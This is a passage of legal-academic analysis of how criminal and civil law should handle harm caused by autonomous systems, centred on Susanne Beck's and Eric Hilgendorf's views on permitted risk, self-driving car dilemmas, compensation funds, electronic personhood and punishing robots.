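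The injured pedestrian in the taxi case was a bystander. Most of the benefit goes to passengers, the taxi business and the manufacturer, and pedestrians gain only if self-driving cars cause fewer accidents than human drivers. The taxi driver has little control over how the sensors work, while the manufacturer has a great deal. If an inexpensive second sensor would have detected the lorry, the manufacturer did not do everything it could. Beck's factors therefore count more against the manufacturer than against the driver.

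The same factors count heavily against autonomous weapons wherever civilians are nearby, because civilians have not chosen the risk and may gain nothing from it. An army has a better case for using such a weapon far from any civilians.

Beck limits her demand for every conceivable precaution. She says that once society accepts a system and some danger to bystanders, nobody can require disproportionate safeguards from its maker or user. She does not say how much a safeguard may cost before it becomes disproportionate. Hilgendorf, in his own chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle, says that manufacturers need not spend so much that they endanger their competitiveness or their existence. This standard is generous to manufacturers, because if one company leaves out an expensive sensor, its rivals could say that competition prevents them from installing it.

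Beck wants an open public debate about where the benefits of autonomous systems outweigh the disadvantages, and wants society to remain free to decide against machines in some areas. Without that debate, the institutions that fund research and license or insure robots will largely decide. But if a programmer is tried before the debate is settled, the judge has to guess what society would accept.

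Hilgendorf also calls for public debate, though he observes that habit and prejudice shape which risks people accept, citing the different attitudes to alcohol and cannabis. He suggests that a state authority could approve collision-avoidance software before it goes on sale. This would help programmers more than a general debate would, because they would know before an accident what the authority expected of them.

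### When a car cannot avoid hitting someone

Hilgendorf applies permitted risk to a harder case, in which someone must decide in advance whom a car will hit. A car approaches the scene of an accident too fast to stop. Three badly injured people lie unconscious on the road, and a fourth has dragged himself to the roadside and is holding on to a signpost. The car will kill the three if it stays in its lane and the fourth if it swerves.

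In Hilgendorf's view, killing an innocent person is always unlawful, however many others it saves. The German defence of necessity requires the protected interest to substantially outweigh the sacrificed one, and three lives do not outweigh one. He cites the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 decision that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner full of innocent passengers.

But Hilgendorf still thinks the number of deaths matters. He imagines a programmer who hates people and designs a car to kill as many as possible whenever an accident is unavoidable. Almost everyone would condemn this, which would make no sense if killing one person were no different from killing several. He therefore proposes degrees of wrong, in which every such killing is wrong but killing fewer people is less wrong.

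Hilgendorf limits this rule to people who are already in the same danger. Suppose three children jump into the road and the car will hit all of them unless it steers slightly. Steering one way would hit one child and steering the other way would hit two, so the car should hit the one. The man at the signpost was not in danger until the car turned towards him. Hilgendorf says the car must not lower his chances of survival to raise those of others, so it should stay in its lane, even though three people will die.

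Another of Hilgendorf's examples weakens this distinction. He says that the pilot of a crashing plane must steer away from a crowded district towards an almost empty one, although a few people there will die. He treats everyone on the ground as equally at risk while the plane is still far away. By that reasoning, if a car detects the accident early enough, all four people might count as equally at risk, and the right answer would depend on the distance.

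Hilgendorf would not call the car's manufacturer negligent, whatever the car does, if the system does much more good than harm and is as safe as the technology reasonably allows. He compares it to seat belts and airbags, which save many lives and occasionally kill someone. A death caused by the system is still unlawful, but that does not by itself make selling the system negligent.

Another criminal lawyer, Engländer, objected that permitted risk presupposes a person who cannot prevent the harm without giving up the activity altogether, whereas someone could have prevented this death by programming the car differently. Hilgendorf replies that Engländer confuses the user, who cannot reprogram the car, with the manufacturer, who can. This is a good answer for the user, but the manufacturer's best defence is that a different program would only have changed who the victim was.

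German legislators have settled part of the problem with the 2021 rules for driverless cars. Collision-avoidance software must give human life the highest priority. If the car cannot avoid endangering one person or another, the software must not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. Section 1e, which contains these requirements, does not specify whether the car should save the larger number of people.

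Beck's taxi case differs from Hilgendorf's dilemmas, in which the software works as designed. Nobody programmed the taxi to choose the pedestrian; its software failed in a way nobody expected. Neither Beck nor Hilgendorf would hold a manufacturer liable if it had taken every reasonable precaution. But Hilgendorf considers automated driving clearly desirable and thinks technology law should support it, whereas Beck thinks society still has to decide where it wants such machines.

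### Harm that goes unpunished

If everyone involved stayed within the permitted risk, nobody has committed a crime, even though the pedestrian is badly injured. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025), a Würzburg dissertation in the series that Beck co-edits, examines whether the law should permit risky but useful systems when this can be the result. The wider question of who is liable for autonomous systems was still on the programme of a conference Hilgendorf held in May 2026 (Universität Würzburg, *Recht innovationsoffen denken*, 2026).

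Horizons' *What happens if a chatbot instigates a murder?*, a magazine article on robots and criminal law, reports that Beck has no problem with an outcome in which nobody is punished. She compares it to road traffic and nuclear power, whose dangers society accepts because they are useful. If people decide to use AI, she says, "we have to live with the possibility that something can go wrong". She wants clear civil liability rules so that the victim still receives compensation.

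In 2020 Beck sounded more worried. She wrote that a society can express its norms more powerfully through criminal statutes and convictions than through private or public law. If criminal law disappeared from the field altogether, society would need another way to express them. She also opposed filling the gap with a criminal law that no longer requires individual responsibility, a requirement she connected with the constitutional protection of human dignity. The two statements are compatible, since someone can accept that some accidents go unpunished and still worry about a whole area of life in which nobody is ever convicted.

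Her worry is weakest where everyone took proper care. Fateh-Moghadam argues that permitted conduct cannot disappoint a legal expectation, so it breaks no norm for punishment to confirm. When a car fails, people may learn only that the technology is less capable than they thought. They still expect the humans who design, program and approve cars to do so properly. If those humans did, convicting one of them would mislead the public.

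Spilgies objects that Quarck assumes a need for punishment without showing that it exists. This objection applies less to Beck, who does not want to punish the car and says only that trust might suffer, though she does not prove this either. Spilgies suggests restorative procedures or technical compliance as alternatives. A restorative procedure that required the manufacturer to explain to the pedestrian what went wrong might even provide some of the communication that Beck finds missing.

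Beck's argument is stronger where someone was careless but nobody can prove it, because a norm has then been broken and the public may well suspect it. According to Fateh-Moghadam, Hilgendorf has proposed a new offence of marketing dangerous AI systems without adequate safeguards. It would apply once someone was hurt, and the prosecutor would not have to prove that better safeguards would have prevented the injury. Fateh-Moghadam objects that such proof is often difficult in cases against doctors too, and that nobody considers the resulting acquittals intolerable.

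Researchers can study whether the public would tolerate permitted risks for machines. Horizons describes an experiment in which Monika Simmler of the University of St. Gallen asked people without legal training to assign guilt to a human, a machine or both. In one case, a train derails after its driver switches on the automatic pilot. Simmler expected that the more control the machine had, the less people would want to punish the human. If she is right, the public may be more willing than Beck fears to see a taxi driver acquitted, although this would not show how people feel about the manufacturer.

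## Whether a robot should be an electronic person

The phrase "electronic person" covers three different proposals. Under the most modest, the law would create an entity that holds money from the people behind a robot and pays anyone the robot injures. A bolder proposal would give robots rights for their own sake, as the law does for people. Some lawyers also want courts to be able to convict and punish a machine. Supporting such a fund doesn't require believing that a robot thinks or feels, so a lawyer can accept it and reject the other two proposals. Beck writes mostly about the fund and treats the other two mainly as open questions.

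### Status as something the law decides

In the slides *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen*, Beck first asks whether lawyers should be debating the status of robots at all. If some beings have a moral status by nature, it makes no sense to ask what use it is to give them one. She therefore assumes that beings have a status only because people ascribe it to them. People may argue for a status from nature, religion, intuition or analogy, or they may simply stipulate one, for instance because it is efficient.

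Beck's scale for companies and machines rises from the capacity to hold rights, through the capacity to act, to the capacity for guilt. This helps to explain why a robot's fund requires so little. A company can own a van whether or not anyone thinks it can be guilty of a crime, and a robot's fund likewise only needs to be able to hold money and owe damages. A robot that signed contracts in its own name would also need a capacity to act, and a robot on trial would need a capacity for guilt.

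Beck lists six possible statuses for a robot, from a mere tool to the equal of a human being. In between, it could count as a messenger, a representative, something like an animal or something like a company. Legislators could also write separate rules for each problem without giving robots a status. Beck thinks such rules would be more precise, but they would need many separate debates and leave the law without a consistent overall scheme.

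As a compromise, she proposes that the law create a special status for machines, such as the electronic person. Lawyers would use neutral concepts such as liability and attribution wherever possible, and human ones such as guilt and autonomy only when necessary.

This would spare courts from deciding whether a robot is self-aware, the problem Beck raised in Berlin in 2010. But calling a pool of money a "person" invites the comparisons with humans that she wants to avoid.

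### A fund that pays for a robot's mistakes

In *ロボット工学と法* ("Robotics and Law"), a lecture given at Chuo University in Tokyo, Beck (2016) describes a household robot that misjudges a situation and sets fire to the home. The cause might be a hardware fault, bad programming, false information from the user or the robot's own "decision", and it will usually be very hard to tell which.

The case for a fund begins with that difficulty, since a neighbour whose flat also burns cannot prove whose mistake caused the fire. Existing liability rules also fit badly. Under the European product liability directive of 1985, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the robot went on sale, and a learning robot may have learned the dangerous behaviour later, in the owner's kitchen. The law also already creates persons when they are useful. A company can own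 property and owe damages, and Beck points out that the law decides which groups receive this status and where it applies. Legislators could therefore create a legal person for a robot and give it money.

Suppose the manufacturer, programmer, seller and owner together pay 100,000 euros into the household robot's fund, and a public register records the robot and its fund. The fire does 60,000 euros of damage to the neighbour's flat. The neighbour sues the robot, shows that it started the fire and receives the 60,000 euros without having to prove that any human made a mistake. If it later emerges that the manufacturer ignored reports of similar fires, the manufacturer has to pay the money back.

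Beck describes this last step in two ways. In the slides, she allows recourse against anyone who provably made a mistake. In the Tokyo lecture, she has the fund pay first and recover the money in cases of intent or gross negligence. If the fund could recover money only in those cases, a manufacturer that made an ordinary careless mistake would lose no more than its contribution and would have less reason to be careful.

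Beck does not say how large the fund should be or who pays once it is empty. If the fire destroyed the whole building, 100,000 euros would cover little of the damage, and the neighbours would need someone else to sue. She would also make the status available to every machine with artificial intelligence that decides automatically and interacts with others, which is a very broad category. It is unclear what would count as one machine when the same software runs in thousands of robots. A separate fund for each robot might be too small for a serious accident, while a single fund for all of them would closely resemble the manufacturer's insurance.

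Beck's chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle describes three other approaches, which would each affect the neighbour differently. If the owner were always liable, the neighbour would know at once whom to sue, but the owner would sometimes pay for the programmer's mistakes. If the neighbour had to prove that a particular person made a mistake, he or she would probably get nothing. Society could also bear the loss, which Beck suggests for socially useful robots. That would make more sense for a care robot in a public hospital than for a machine bought to do housework.

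Beck says each approach rests on assumptions about who profits from the robot, who controls it and who should pay for its mistakes. She adds that creating a legal entity would give the victim someone to claim money from, though it would not by itself solve every problem or necessarily exclude the other approaches.

Compulsory insurance also gives victims a reliable source of money. Someone injured by a car in Germany can claim directly from its insurer, even though the car is not a legal person. The argument for the fund therefore shows that victims need such a source, but not that the source must be a legal person.

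An electronic person might be more useful in contract law. In their article on the German dispute, *Roboter als Rechtssubjekte*, Forster and Rieder (2021) point out that many transactions already take place without human involvement, for example in high-frequency trading. They suggest that an electronic person could fill a gap here as well as in liability. But Beck finds an older solution very persuasive, namely the German rules for people who sign a blank form and let someone else fill it in. Under these rules, an electronic agent's declarations would count as its user's. If a household robot ordered too much washing powder, its owner would owe the shop the price, so no electronic person would be needed.

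### Beck's reservations and how her position developed

Beck had already touched on the electronic person in her Berlin talk. In 2012 she, Hilgendorf and four colleagues wrote the part on electronic personhood in a proposal for a European green paper on robot law. Her 2013 essay on the subject has almost the same title as the status slides, and its subtitle mentions advantages and disadvantages. So she was already weighing the idea while she was helping to develop it.

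Beck's 2015 article in the journal *AI & Society*, "The problem of ascribing legal responsibility in the case of robotics", is about the problem that a victim may have nobody to hold responsible. She discusses the electronic person as one of several solutions, and warns that these solutions would affect how people understand personhood, dignity and responsibility. In a shortened version from 2018, she also warns that words such as "decision" and "learning" are only loose analogies when applied to machines.

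Beck is most favourable to electronic personhood in her Tokyo lecture, where she says that a new legal status could symbolise the cooperation between a robot's manufacturer and its user. Going beyond the fund, she also says lawyers should discuss whether highly autonomous robots might hold fundamental rights, and asks what an electronic person would mean for criminal law. She does not answer either question, because she thinks the concepts of a legal subject and of responsibility are too complex to settle in one lecture.

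Beck sets out her reservations most fully in her 2018 chapter in Hilgendorf and Feldle. She thinks creating a new entity would pose no great problem for the legal system, especially if the institutions that fund, license and insure robots take on more responsibility in the background. Her doubts concern the people who would have to live with it. She argues that whoever society holds responsible must be able to "respond". A human response may help a victim come to terms with the injury, and society also needs someone to answer for wrongs that it normally attributes to humans.

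Besides the 60,000 euros, the neighbour in the fire case might want an explanation of why the robot started the fire, an apology, and a promise to fix the fault. A fund can provide none of these. A company cannot feel regret either, but its managers can meet the victim, whereas an electronic person has no managers unless legislators provide some. This is a good reason to keep the manufacturer involved after the fund has paid. It is a weaker reason to reject the fund, because insurance also compensates victims without an apology.

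Beck also says that responding requires some kind of freedom, at least from external force. This is a much stronger objection to blaming a robot than to making its fund pay.

Beck's other reservation is that people who build machines to decide for them give away part of their social identity, or rebuild it to include the machines. The washing powder order is a small example. If it counts as the owner's order, the law treats the robot as an extension of the owner's will. But if the robot is a person, the order is its own, and the owner has handed over a part of life they used to be responsible for. Beck concludes only that legislators should make such changes consciously, not that they must avoid them.

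In the slides for a July 2018 talk, *Intelligent Agents and the Law*, Beck lists electronic personhood among possible solutions, but only asks whether a legal status for machines is possible and sensible, what its conditions would be, and what legal and social consequences it would have. In her 2020 article, she can imagine collective bodies that bear liability, or insurance schemes, but thinks they belong in civil law. She does not develop the idea of an electronic person in that article.

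Beck is more cautious in 2018 than in Tokyo, but she never describes this as a change of mind, and it may not be one. She already listed the disadvantages of status debates in the early slides, and in 2018 she still leaves room for a new entity.

### The European debate

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of compensating people for harm that robots cause, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a register, and limited liability for manufacturers and owners who paid into the fund. The most controversial was a special legal status under which the most sophisticated robots could become electronic persons. *Apples, oranges, robots*, an article on misunderstandings about the legal status of AI, quotes the clause as making these robots "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

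The Parliament therefore had compensation in mind, as Beck did. But it listed the fund and the electronic person as separate options, which supports the view that a fund does not have to be a person.

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter. Horizons reports that they considered it premature because people overestimate what AI can do, and that they probably also feared it would slow innovation. The signatories also argued on legal grounds that a robot with the status of a natural person would hold human rights, and that a company is no better a model because humans represent and direct it.

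AI has become far more capable since 2018, so the complaint that the idea is premature is now much weaker. The point about human rights is a good objection to treating robots like people, but it does not apply to a fund whose only right is to hold money. The comparison with companies raises a practical difficulty for Beck. Her fund has humans behind it, since they pay for it, but somebody would also have to manage the money and defend the robot in court. If the manufacturer did this, it would have an interest in paying as little as possible.

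The Parliament later dropped the idea. In October 2020 it declared that AI systems do not need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. That is true, but it does not help a victim who cannot find out which of these people was responsible.

European legislators have since tackled this problem through product liability. A directive they adopted in 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product. Judges deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. In 2025, the Commission withdrew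 a companion proposal on AI and fault-based liability.

The neighbour in the fire case would be much better off under these rules than under the 1985 directive, but she would still have to show that a defect was likely. She could lose if the robot was as safe as anyone could expect, or if the fire started because its owner gave it false information. In many countries the manufacturer could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Beck's fund would pay in all these cases, and so would compulsory insurance that covered the robot regardless of fault. Insurance would be the simpler way for legislators to close the remaining gap.

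### Whether courts could punish a robot

In the Tokyo lecture, Beck uses the debate about free will to consider whether a machine deserves punishment. Some brain researchers had suggested that people's decisions are not free, and criminal lawyers had replied that criminal law would still have a purpose if this were true. Beck wonders what follows for robots. If a person can be responsible even though causes outside their control determine their choices, then the fact that humans supplied a robot's programming, information and values does not by itself rule out its responsibility, and the ability to decide might be enough.

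She adds that science cannot settle the matter, because responsibility is something a community ascribes. Even proof that a machine thinks exactly like a person would only give society a reason to consider holding it responsible. Her argument removes one objection to punishing robots, but it is not a reason to punish them. A person whose choices have causes can still understand a prohibition and the blame for breaking it, while a machine may be able to decide without understanding either.

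Beck also argues by comparison with companies. Many countries punish companies, and although Germany did not, lawyers there were increasingly discussing it. She says that anyone who accepts punishing companies would find almost no obstacle to punishing electronic persons.

The parallel with punishing companies seems too hasty. When a court fines a company, the owners lose money and can replace the managers. If a court fined the household robot, the money would come out of the fund meant to compensate the next victim. Möllenbeck's 2025 book on criminal law for machines also rejects the parallel, because punishing a company affects the people behind it, whereas punishing an electronic person would affect only the AI. Möllenbeck also argues that if the electronic person is liable, no human can be liable for the same damage. Beck's fund avoids this because she keeps recourse against a manufacturer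 or user who was at fault.

Simmler and Markwalder, two criminal lawyers at the University of St. Gallen, link robot guilt to the nature of culpability and legal personhood. Nora Markwalder told Horizons that most people would find it absurd to punish a robot, and that the law does not currently allow it. But she would consider punishment entirely reasonable if machines one day make truly independent decisions. Its purpose would be to show that nobody may kill with impunity, whether or not the machine improved. A court might restrict the robot's computing capacity or scrap it as a kind of death sentence.

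Her proposal depends on whether the public would understand scrapping a robot as punishment. Owners already scrap dangerous machines for safety reasons, and nobody thinks the machines are being punished. Scrapping a robot could express blame only if people already saw it as someone who could have obeyed the law. Markwalder's condition about independent decisions partly addresses this, but people might still regard a machine that decides independently as a thing.

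Sabine Gless, a criminal lawyer in Basel, told the same magazine that there are more urgent problems, such as data protection and liability for self-driving cars. After an accident, she said, it is always humans who answer for it. Beck likewise puts the public debate about where to use AI ahead of the question of how to punish robots. In 2020 she called punishing autonomous systems politically unimaginable for the foreseeable future.

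That is a prediction about politics, not a claim that punishing a machine would be wrong or impossible in principle. Quarck, whose dissertation also appeared in 2025, would punish the AI itself to protect confidence in the law, and Möllenbeck is likewise more open to the idea than most German criminal lawyers. Beck shares Quarck's concern about confidence, but she requires that a responsible party be able to respond, which is a high standard for any machine. Quarck would have to show that convicting a robot gives the victim and the public an answer they could not get by repairing it, compensating the victim and questioning its builders.
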